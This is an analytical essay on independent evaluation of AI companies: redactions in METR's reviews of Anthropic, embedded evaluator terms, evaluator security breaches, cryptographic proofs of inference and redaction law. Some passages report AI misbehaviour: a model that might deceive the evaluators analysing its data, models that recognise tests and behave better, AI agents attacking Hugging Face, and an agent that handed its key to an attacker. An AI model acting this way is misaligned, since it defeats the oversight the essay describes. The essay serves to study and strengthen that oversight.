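The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate, so it wasn't false. But it left out how close that estimate was to a doubling and how uncertain the company was. Someone who read only the public version would have thought Anthropic was sure it hadn't reached a doubling, when the company considered this an open question.

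The uncertainty mattered because companies use measures like this to decide when they need stronger precautions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the November assessment, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra went further in a post quoted by Mowshowitz, writing that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already.

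The difference in wording has no obvious security reason. An attacker would gain nothing from learning that Anthropic was unsure whether its research had sped up by slightly less or slightly more than a factor of two. A rival would gain very little, since the company had already said the figure was below two. Anthropic could have stated its doubt in one sentence without revealing any technical details.

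### Attack or competition?

Anthropic cited competition more often than attack as a reason for redacting. In March 2026, it labelled each redaction with a reason, and four of the five were for intellectual property. In October 2025, it cited both misuse and commercial sensitivity without saying which applied to which passage. In November 2026, when the redactions mattered most, it said the information could help other developers move faster. Anthropic can argue that this is also a safety reason, because slower rivals give everyone more time, but it is different from the concern that someone will use the information to attack or misuse a model.

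The number of redactions doesn't measure how much each one matters, since one passage about a safeguard might be more sensitive than four about training methods. But METR saw all five March passages and thought none would have significantly improved the public's understanding of the risk.

How much the redactions mattered depended more on the subject of each review than on its date. Two items were material in October 2025, hardly anything was in March 2026, and most of the key evidence was missing in November. METR could use its own tests, the system card and weeks of public use to judge whether one model could carry out sabotage. But a reviewer needs a company's research records to judge how fast its research is going, and those are what a rival would most like to read. As long as developers treat those records as trade secrets, claims about automated research will be the hardest for the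 public to check.

METR also had much closer access in November than before. A reviewer who sees only a finished report can't point out that the company withheld its internal forecasts or training figures. Some of the increase in important redactions may therefore mean that METR saw more of the evidence. The same kind of material was probably just as secret before 2026, but nobody outside the company could say so.

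### Publishing the evidence as well as the verdict

In September 2026, two months before that assessment, Cotra argued that developers and evaluators should publish the evidence about risk as well as their verdicts. METR's reviews of Anthropic support this argument, because the verdicts alone don't show how much the case for low risk changed. METR has endorsed all five of the Anthropic risk reports it reviewed, agreeing each time that the risk was low or very low. In October 2025 it found the evidence good enough to support that conclusion. By May 2026 it thought the evidence in the report inadequate and relied on other sources. In October it relied mainly on the models' limited abilities, and in November it suspected that the models had already crossed a warning threshold.

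Evidence with several plausible interpretations also benefits most from a second reader. If a model fails a simple test, most experts will draw the same conclusion, so it matters less who reads the result. But when researchers at METR and Anthropic both struggle to interpret internal data, other experts might interpret it differently. The November redactions removed this kind of evidence.

Developers can reply that publication isn't necessary if a trusted outsider sees everything and reports honestly. Anthropic came close to this position when a UK parliamentary committee asked for the unredacted assessment. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic had given METR access so that an independent organisation could assess the acceleration. White declined to give the committee the missing information, describing it as highly commercially sensitive.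 White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

Vetted access restores some of the scrutiny lost to secrecy. METR caught mistakes, had doubtful claims corrected and warned readers where its conclusions depended on hidden evidence. Public argument would not have revealed the private doubt about the factor of two. When a detail would help attackers or rivals and few people need to see it, a report from a vetted reviewer may be the best the public can get.

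But the reply is a weaker reason for having only one reviewer. Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, wrote back the same day to ask for the unredacted assessment in confidence by 11 December. He accepted that commercial sensitivity can justify keeping the material from the public, but not that it prevents a company from showing the material privately to a parliamentary committee. The committee doesn't compete with Anthropic, so the company would need a different objection, such as the risk of a leak. Anthropic did not raise that risk in its letter of 4 December. In the United States, Mowshowitz backs a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena the company.

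### One developer and one main reviewer

All five reviews of risk reports that METR lists among its updates are about Anthropic, so they can't show whether other developers' private evidence would support their public claims better or worse than Anthropic's does. Anthropic may have more to hide than its rivals, or it may just have been more willing to let outsiders look. Reviewers can't make the same comparison for a company that never writes a detailed risk report.

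The four-company study doesn't fill this gap. METR let each company leave silently at any point before it approved the use of its private information, so readers can't know whether another company took part and withdrew. A company with alarming evidence would have had the strongest reason to withdraw. METR wants later assessments to follow clearer standards on what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public. It tentatively planned a second round for late 2026.

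Relying on one main reviewer creates a different problem. METR decides which redactions are important enough to mention, and nobody else who has seen the redacted passages has published an independent opinion on them. METR's judgement may be good, and it doesn't depend on Anthropic's money, but it needs Anthropic to let it back in for future reviews. METR acknowledges that it relies on companies in general for this kind of access. A second evaluator could read the same files before seeing METR's conclusions. If the two disagreed about the risk or about which redactions mattered, their disagreement would give the public information that METR's review alone can't provide.

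## Can evaluators be shown secrets without leaking them?

A second evaluator would mean a second group of people who know a company's secrets. Governments that agree to limit their weapons face a similar problem. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this problem explains why rival states keep paying for weapons when both would gain from an agreement to hold fewer. Each side has to check on the other, but an inspector who sees enough to confirm that a state is keeping its promise may also see enough to help an enemy attack it. For example, someone who searches military bases for banned missiles will learn where the permitted ones are.

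In simplified form, an agreement needs a level of inspection t with

t_min ≤ t ≤ t_max,

where t_min is the least that would reliably catch cheating and t_max is the most that a state can allow without endangering itself. If t_min is higher than t_max, no inspection will satisfy both sides. Coe and Vaynman found evidence of this conflict in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

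Brundage and colleagues set the same two conditions for AI audits. Access must be deep enough to assure the auditors and "secure enough to reassure auditees". Companies are in one respect in an easier position than states, because METR doesn't build competing models, whereas an arms inspector may work for the enemy. A company mainly has to fear that an evaluator will be careless, get hacked or later take a job with a rival. To reduce the risk from job moves, Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. They also note that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, possible buyers and hired hackers under strict terms.

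The harder version of the problem would return if rival governments wanted to inspect each other's AI companies.

### Limiting what evaluators can take away

A developer can keep a model's weights on its own computers and give an evaluator a remote interface with extra permissions, such as permission to see full reasoning traces or use a version without filters. The developer can log every request and close the account at any moment. But the evaluator can run only the analyses that the interface allows, and the developer can read the evaluator's test questions unless it agrees not to keep them. Anyone who steals the evaluator's login also gets the extra permissions, which makes that login a better target than an ordinary customer's.

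A company can let evaluators read documents and internal data on a company laptop in its offices. It then controls the equipment and can watch for copying. However, the evaluators may be unable to use their own software or consult colleagues who aren't cleared. They also depend on the company to find the right files.

METR accepted limits of this kind when it investigated how OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face. *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026), by a security blogger scornful of METR, lists these limits from METR's own account. METR worked at OpenAI's offices on data that OpenAI had assembled. For its first two visits, it had only 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. It received the full set on the third visit. METR had no access to the main model involved, and neither did OpenAI's own researchers. To analyse the data, METR used another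 OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident, and it admitted that its methods would be unreliable if that model had tried to deceive it.

That admission also bears on a suggestion by Brundage and colleagues that an AI could summarise material too sensitive for auditors to read. The auditors would have to trust the summary. They could first test the AI on documents with known problems, but a model with a stake in the result might behave differently on the sensitive material.

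Vetting lowers the chance that an evaluator will sell or carelessly reveal a secret. METR, for example, runs background and reference checks on the people it hires. But vetting shrinks an already small group of experts, and a company that does the vetting itself could use it to keep out its critics.

A company can also divide its secrets, for example by showing one evaluator its safeguards and another its training records. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose each of three evaluators has an independent 2% chance of a serious leak in a year. If all three see everything, the chance that everything leaks is 1 − 0.98³, or about 6%. If each sees a different third, the chance of some leak is the same, but a single leak exposes only a third of the material. The drawback is that no evaluator sees everything. An evaluator who knows that training put pressure on a model's reasoning traces will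 interpret a monitor's good results differently from one who doesn't.

### What embedded evaluators may see

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR nearly the same access as an employee. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents this access as an alternative to publishing sensitive details. The company wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does, and to share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

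EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR's team has six members, who use Anthropic's equipment and work in its offices. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk assessment team. This standard is useful because the evaluators can see roughly what the people who write Anthropic's risk reports see. But if the company keeps a project from its own risk team, METR may not hear of it either.

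Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Embedded work is hard to repeat because an outsider who doubts a finding can't open the same files.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. If those scopes overlap little, a leak from one assessor would expose only part of what OpenAI has shared. But the four might then have to pool their findings before anyone could judge the company as a whole.

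METR is on both companies' lists, and it held private information from Google and Meta for its study of rogue deployments. Working with several companies helps METR notice when one of them is doing something unusual, but it also means that a single break-in at METR could expose the secrets of several rivals.

### When the evaluator is the weak point

METR had two security incidents in the first half of 2026. In its account of them, METR (2026) sorts its data into four categories. The table shows what happened to the data in each category.

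| Category | Examples | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Released transcripts and results | Already public |
| General model access | Unpublished results on public models, and keys (long passwords for software) to those models | Attackers stole one key |
| Sensitive model access | Output from private models, hidden reasoning traces, and keys to unreleased models or models without safeguards | METR exposed some output by accident, but believes the attackers didn't see it |
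| Highly sensitive | Architecture, training processes, release dates, internal incidents at AI companies | Not reached, as far as METR knows |

The first incident began in March, when a METR researcher ran AI agents on a personal rented server. The researcher had used AI to build most of the app that controlled the agents, and a fault in the app silently turned off its login check, so anyone on the internet could use it for several days. An attacker found the server and asked one of the agents for its key, which the agent provided. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key for about $600,000 worth of usage of public models.

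METR was slow to notice because its own tests use models so heavily. The key also had no spending limit, and the developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR didn't get the bill that would usually have alerted it.

In May, attackers targeted METR, seemingly for money and perhaps for access to frontier models. They used AI agents to search its public systems for flaws, tried stolen passwords and sent staff deceptive messages. After a tip-off, METR shut down nearly all its public services and cut staff access to sensitive data while it investigated.

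Around that time, METR's public website for reading transcripts had a flaw that could have let a visitor reach unpublished data. Its database should have held nothing sensitive, but somebody had mistakenly included output from sensitive models. METR took the faulty component offline with the rest, then restored it a few days later without noticing the flaw. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw, and METR paid a reward. The attackers had tried the same component in passing, but METR found no sign that they found the flaw.

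METR's rule of keeping most staff away from sensitive material worked in March, because the researcher had no access worth stealing beyond that one key. In May the rule failed, and METR was lucky. Neither incident shows how METR would fare against a serious spy agency, because the attackers were looking for exposed keys and easy entry points. That puts them closer to level 2 on RAND's scale than to the state groups at level 4.

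METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public websites from its internal systems and set up alerts for unusual use of its keys. An outside auditor had already examined the safeguards on its evaluation platform for METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025). But a Type 1 audit assesses whether controls are suitably designed as of one date, not whether people follow them in the months afterwards, and the March theft happened on a personal server outside the platform.

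In February, METR (2026) had also published its rules for confidential material, which set out six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers on an evaluation know which developer's model they are testing, and they refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even among themselves. Each evaluation gets its own private copy of the testing code. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

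The rules warn of leaks that are easy to overlook. A meeting title can appear on the screen outside a conference room. An employee who confirms that METR does *not* have access to one model tells listeners something about the others, and a bet on a public prediction market can reveal what the bettor knows.

Staff must also base any comments about AI companies on public information and avoid sweeping statements, such as saying that no lab is close to a certain ability. These rules protect the companies, but they also keep some of the best-informed outsiders from speaking freely in public debate.

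When evaluators work in a company's offices, the files stay on the company's equipment, which reduces the danger from weak security at the evaluators' own offices. The evaluators could still leak what they remember. But METR's six people add little to the thousands of employees and contractors who already work with frontier developers, and Anthropic's trouble that spring with access to Mythos Preview came from contractors, not evaluators. A company therefore has a weak case for refusing evaluators on security grounds unless it is equally strict with everyone else.

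### Committing to a hidden model

Evaluators can use cryptography to check some facts about a model without seeing it. The simplest tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of digits, often 256 bits long. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

A developer can therefore publish the hash of its weights file as a commitment. If it later shows the file to someone, that person can compute the hash and confirm that the file is the same. The developer usually adds a secret random number to the file before hashing it. Otherwise, anyone who suspected the developer of secretly running a model from the internet could hash that model and compare the hashes.

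An embedded evaluator can use a plain hash to check whether the weights on the test server match those on a public server a month later. But the evaluator needs access to both files and has to trust that the computer is running the file it reports, so an outsider needs a stronger method.

### Proving a fact without revealing the secret

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston designed a physical version for arms inspectors in 2014. Suppose an inspector wants to know whether a warhead is genuine but mustn't learn how it works. Neutrons sent through the warhead onto a bank of detectors would produce a picture of its insides. If a genuine warhead adds N neutrons to the count at one detector, the owner secretly loads that detector with T − N beforehand. The total is then

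(T − N) + N = T

at every detector, and the inspector sees a blank picture. A fake leaves marks. To stop the owner from preparing special detectors for a fake, the inspector chooses at random which set to use on the suspect warhead and which on one already known to be real.

Proofs about AI models do the same sort of thing with numbers. In outline, they work like this:

1. The developer commits to its weights.
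2. It runs the model on a prompt and writes the run as a very long list of equations, which hold only if it did every step correctly with the committed weights.
3. It combines the equations at random and proves that the combination holds. If even one equation is false, a random combination will almost certainly fail.
4. It masks the numbers in the proof with random ones, as the warhead's owner does with the detectors, so that the weights stay hidden.
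5. It takes the random choices from a hash of everything it has committed to so far. It can't pick convenient ones, and the checker doesn't have to be present.

Checking at random saves a lot of work. Most of a language model's calculation consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. To test the claim that tables A and B multiply to give C, a checker can pick a random column of numbers r and see whether

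A(Br) = Cr.

For tables with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the full multiplication takes about a billion steps and the test takes about three million. A wrong C almost never passes if the checker draws r from a large enough range.

### FlashProve

For years such proofs were far too slow for large models. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, estimate that earlier proofs were thousands of times slower than normal use. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* mentions a 2025 system that took 150 seconds per token on one processor core for a model with 8 billion weights.

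In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype it had built with researchers at MIT, the Swiss university EPFL and the company StarkWare. According to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), a provider can commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. Anthropic envisions uses from consumer products to its own internal security, and suggests that such proofs could help verify whether developers are obeying limits on the pace of AI development.

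The test model was Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the main figures:

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, once for roughly 16 million requests |
| Downloading the commitment | 6.5 MB |
| Making proofs | About 110 tokens a second on one Nvidia H100 chip |
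| Downloading a proof for 1,024 tokens | About 19 MB |
| Checking that proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 on one |
| Overhead compared with ordinary use | About 72 times per chip, and 94 times under the heaviest load |

A developer could hardly afford to prove every reply at 72 times the normal cost, but it could prove a few.

The team used Lean, the proof-checking language, to show that under the protocol an honest proof passes, a false claim almost never does, and the proof doesn't reveal the weights. However, Anthropic won't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code describe exactly the same system, so people still have to compare them.

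No part of the program that makes the proofs has been formally verified. A mistake in it shouldn't lead to a false claim being accepted, because the checker's program would reject the claim, but it could leak information about the weights. The developer bears that risk and may be reluctant to try the prototype on its most valuable model. The test used Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights are public, so it put no secret at risk.

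### Is the tested model the one people use?

Suppose a developer gives an evaluator a new model in March and releases it in April. The evaluator finds the model safe, but wants to know whether customers get the same model or one the developer has since retrained to comply with more requests.

The developer publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights before the test. During the test, the evaluator chooses some replies after they arrive and asks for proofs that they came from the committed model. After release, the evaluator opens ordinary customer accounts, uses the product for a while, then picks 300 of the replies at random and demands the same proofs. If they all pass, the same weights produced both the replies in the test and the replies to customers.

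The evaluator has to choose which replies to check after the developer has sent them. Otherwise, the developer could use the tested model only for replies it knew it would have to prove came from that model. By the 3/n rule for tests that find no failures, 300 random checks would have about a 95% chance of exposing a developer that secretly used another model for 1% of replies.

At FlashProve's speeds, with about 1,000 tokens per reply, the developer would need around 47 minutes on one chip to make the 300 proofs. The evaluator would download about 5.6 GB and spend about an hour and a half checking the proofs. Even if the developer proved one in every 10,000 replies to all its customers, its computing bill would rise by less than 1%.

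A proof made later has to reproduce the original reply exactly, which is difficult because tiny rounding differences between chips can change a model's words. Developers also often compress a model before release to make it cheaper to run. This changes the weights and therefore the commitment, so the evaluator would have to test the compressed version.

Developers update their models often, and each update would need a new commitment, which would help evaluators. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to expire automatically when the facts behind them change, and a new commitment would show everyone that the March test no longer covers the product.

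### Cheaper checks and secure chips

Other methods save time by proving less. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the developer commits to the steps of a calculation and then reveals a few that the checker picks at random. This takes much less computation than a full proof, but a developer who falsified only a few steps might not be caught. The method suits audits, where a company that gets caught even once has a lot to lose.

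*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) takes a compact fingerprint of the numbers inside the model as it runs. A changed model leaves a different fingerprint. But the checker has to run the model too to compare fingerprints, so the method works best when the weights are published or the evaluator already has a copy.

Secure hardware protects the evaluator's secrets as well as the developer's. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area of memory that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. An evaluator and a developer could use one as follows:

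1. They agree on a program that runs the evaluator's questions through the model and reports only the scores.
2. The chip loads the program, hashes it and signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built in.
3. Both sides check the signature, so they know that the chip is genuine and has loaded the agreed program.
4. The developer sends its weights and the evaluator its questions, each encrypted so that only the sealed program can read them.
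5. The program runs the test, reports the scores and erases the rest. It can also report a hash of the weights, to tie the result to a particular model.

Neither side learns the other's secret. A zero-knowledge proof of the kind FlashProve makes doesn't offer this, because the developer has to read the prompt to run the model on it.

Such chips are on sale now and run far faster than FlashProve's proofs, but both sides have to trust the manufacturer. noze warns that sophisticated physical attacks fall outside the chips' protection. This matters more in an audit than in ordinary business, because the machine may be on the premises of the company being audited. If the evaluator keeps the machine instead, the developer has to worry that its weights could be stolen. They could agree on a data centre that neither controls.

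A sealed test works well for running a fixed list of dangerous biology questions that nobody wants to publish, but poorly for jailbreaking, where a tester reads a reply, notices something odd and tries a new idea. A program that lets the tester see every reply and every internal number no longer hides much.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof that a certain model gave a certain answer doesn't show that the test was a good one. The proof will still pass if the evaluator asks easy questions, or if the model recognises the test and behaves better than it otherwise would.

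The same weights can also behave differently in different products. A proof about the weights doesn't show which tools a product gives the model, what instructions it adds or whether a filter reads the reply. When Anthropic's contractors used its models without the biological filters for 11 months, FlashProve could have confirmed that they were using the right model, but not that the filters were missing. A developer could also commit to its filters and prove that they ran on a given reply, but each proof would cover only that reply.

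Leaving things out is the hardest kind of cheating to catch this way. A company could run ten safety tests, fail three, and supply valid proofs for the other seven. It could avoid suspicion of hiding failures by committing to the full list of tests before running any, though it might still have tried some out beforehand. A company could also prove that all its customers get the tested model, but let its own staff use a stronger one that no evaluator knows about. To find that model, evaluators would have to account for the company's chips and ask its staff what they were running on them.

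## Who decides what may be withheld?

An evaluator who has seen a company's secrets usually needs the company's permission to publish them. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". A few days later, OpenAI promised evaluators "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies were privately asking for significant control over what evaluators could publish.

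The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would take trade secrets to rivals. One idea under discussion was to have company staff watch the evaluators. Another was to bar evaluators from working inside two companies at once, which could have forced METR to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI. A third person, who knew about earlier dealings with the companies, told Reuters that information they consider crucial intellectual property can also matter for judging a model's risk. Both companies may also soon go public, hoping for trillion-dollar valuations, which gives them a reason to withhold bad news as well as trade secrets.

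Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict control over those publications on 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that newly hired firms must let it check and approve their reports until they know its models better. OpenAI denied wanting to approve entire reports. It said it wanted only to remove secret details, and that evaluators could tell readers about large cuts.

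The two main sources are anonymous, but Anthropic's reply confirms part of their account. A company that approves a new evaluator's reports has editorial control over them, even if it plans to give up that control later.

### What the evaluators agreed to

Anthropic announced METR's terms on 15 October. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR can publish its conclusions without a veto, but according to EconoTimes, Anthropic can still require it to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

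For the November assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up, the company could redact any non-public information, which includes nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees. Anthropic did remove most of the best evidence, but METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on them.

In November OpenAI announced its own arrangements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Constantin (2026) had reported in September, in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, that the company's principles for outside assessors included time to fix findings before publication. Delaying publication of a weakness in a safeguard works like coordinated disclosure of a software flaw. A delay is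 harder to justify when the finding is that a company overstated its safety, because attackers can't exploit that.

Two of OpenAI's assessors, Apollo Research and Transluce, have described their terms in more detail. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce sets out its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
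|---|---|---|---|
| What the company may have removed | Any non-public information | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator may tell readers | That Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on them | How redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them | Whether redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI refused |

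Apollo's rule against removing findings because they are unfavourable is useful, but OpenAI can still remove the evidence for those findings. If it did, readers would see an alarming conclusion with little support, and OpenAI could dispute that conclusion without showing them the evidence.

Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. METR's terms at Anthropic were better in this respect, since METR could publish scores for unreleased models. If a company's most capable model is unreleased, a restriction like the one on Transluce may keep the most important results from the public.

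Transluce can appeal OpenAI's redactions, first to a contact at the company and then to its executives and the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly, and the committee will receive the unredacted report. Transluce calls the committee independent, though it is part of the organisation under review. The committee's members can at least compare the redacted and unredacted versions and ask why a passage was removed.

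NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that safety researchers it spoke to thought the programme fell far short of the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Transluce itself writes that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. An evaluator can report a redaction only if it saw the original passage, so narrow access can conceal more than a redaction would. Transluce's right to publish the requests that OpenAI refuses partly remedies this.

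### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also learn from a company's staff, who may have more to lose by talking. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal reported an allegation that they had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026).

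OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no details of what the three had shared.

ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives the researchers' account. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on ensuring that AI systems can still be monitored, and the researchers say in their joint letter that he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

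Both sides could be partly right, since someone can break a rule on confidential material while trying to help an investigation. Without knowing what the three shared, outsiders can't judge whether the rule was reasonable or whether the three broke it, and OpenAI has reason to keep that material confidential.

The dismissals could affect later evaluations regardless of who was right. The researchers said in their letter that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. An employee who isn't sure what the rules allow may answer an evaluator's question vaguely or avoid the evaluator altogether, and readers would see no redaction mark to show that anything was missing.

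Under OpenAI's terms for Apollo, announced weeks later, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and casual mistakes by its staff, but it also lets the company hold back a true account that has no other proof. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

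### Who chooses the evaluator?

Anthropic and OpenAI choose who examines them, and experts told Reuters that this threatens the evaluators' independence. A company can favour evaluators who ask for little access or rarely argue about redactions. METR relies on good relations with companies, and this limited its objections to redactions in the four-company study. However, METR says it sent the companies a near-final draft a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval.

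Financial ties can add to the problem. In September Anthropic named Faculty, which Stan describes as the AI arm of Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays the firm, though it admitted when announcing the deal that evaluation shouldn't work this way. A month later Anthropic wrote that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in a company they evaluate. METR took no payment for its November assessment and Transluce takes none from OpenAI, but OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who come to its offices. Mowshowitz mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, another of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly refused. Its assessments will mainly serve OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work.

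Companies could reply that few organisations have the skill to evaluate their models, and that nobody else has offered to appoint the evaluators. A legislature could have a public body choose the evaluators or settle disputes over redactions. The American state laws on frontier AI mostly leave those decisions to the companies.

### What state laws let companies remove

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and a report with each new frontier model. A company may redact these documents to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what the redaction is meant to protect, and keep the unredacted versions for five years.

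The law gives no official an automatic right to read the redacted text. California's attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation and could presumably demand the text during an investigation, but would first need a reason to suspect the redaction.

An employee could provide that reason. SB 53 protects safety staff who report a serious danger to the attorney general, to federal authorities or to people inside the company with the power to act. The protection doesn't extend to reports made to outside evaluators such as METR. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company might break the law if it publishes a reassuring summary and redacts the figures that contradict it.

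*New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) compared California's draft bill with those in New York, Illinois and Michigan. All four let companies redact on similar grounds and required a similar explanation. Under every draft but California's, the attorney general could ask for the full text, and in New York the homeland security division could too. But no official had to ask, and the drafts didn't set out what an official could do after finding an improper redaction.

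New York's RAISE Act, whose final version closely follows California's law, takes effect in January 2027. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, goes further on outside checks by requiring large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028.

An auditor could compare the public and private versions of a document, which an ordinary reader can't do. But Hattingh doubted that the kind of audit proposed in the 2025 drafts would settle disputes over trade secrets. The developer would choose the auditor, whose job would cover much more than redactions. Deciding whether something is a trade secret also takes evidence and legal argument.

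### Almost anything can be a trade secret

American law generally treats information as a trade secret if the company keeps it secret and the secrecy makes it commercially valuable. Hattingh points out that an AI company could apply this to much more than weights and algorithms. Knowledge of what doesn't work can qualify, and so can the fact that a company has achieved a particular ability.

Safety information can therefore be a genuine trade secret. Hattingh imagines a developer that invents a very efficient test for dangerous abilities. A rival that knew the basic idea could reproduce the test. The developer could remove the whole procedure from its published framework and still comply with the law. The public would know that the company tests its models, but not whether the test is any good.

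A company can also claim a trade secret that a court would reject. Courts usually rule only after someone challenges the claim, and until then the company has an incentive to redact. Secrecy claims meet more resistance in other industries. Under federal rules on hazardous chemicals, for example, a company may have to justify its claim to the government, and members of the public can petition to have it challenged.

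Hattingh proposed two changes. The first would bar companies from citing trade secrecy to withhold information the public needs to understand a catastrophic risk, though they could still withhold it on other grounds, such as public safety. The second would have companies send their redactions and reasons to the attorney general, who could challenge a claim after hearing the company and looking for another way to inform the public. California enacted SB 53 two weeks after the article appeared, without a public-interest exception of this kind.

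Adding a disclosure rule may be harder after the government has promised developers secrecy. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property, and courts treat trade secrets as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the Supreme Court considered a law that let a federal agency publish data about pesticides. The Court held that publishing data Monsanto had submitted under a promise of secrecy was a taking, but publishing data it submitted later, without such a promise, was not.

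A lower court went further in 2002 and blocked a law that would have let a state publish the ingredients of tobacco products. The state had not explicitly promised secrecy, but the court found that Philip Morris could reasonably expect it because the law had traditionally allowed ingredients to be kept secret. Hattingh fears that today's AI laws will create the same expectation. A state could avoid the problem by offering companies something in return for disclosure, such as protection from some lawsuits, or by paying compensation.

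The proposed exception would apply only when disclosure was "necessary to reasonably inform the public", and the company would be the first to judge whether it was. Unless the attorney general's office employs people who understand AI testing, it may accept whatever the company decides.

### Full reports to a European regulator

The European Union relies more on confidential reports. Its AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce serious risks from the most powerful general-purpose models. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Signatories give the EU's AI Office their safety frameworks and a report on each model, without redactions unless a national security law requires them. They can't withhold passages from the office as trade secrets, but its officials have a duty of confidentiality.

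The public gets less, because a company has to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The company may leave out anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Unlike California's law, the code doesn't require it to mark and explain each omission.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies for giving it incomplete or misleading information. The fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a €600 million fine, hundreds of times the maximum for a first violation in California or New York.

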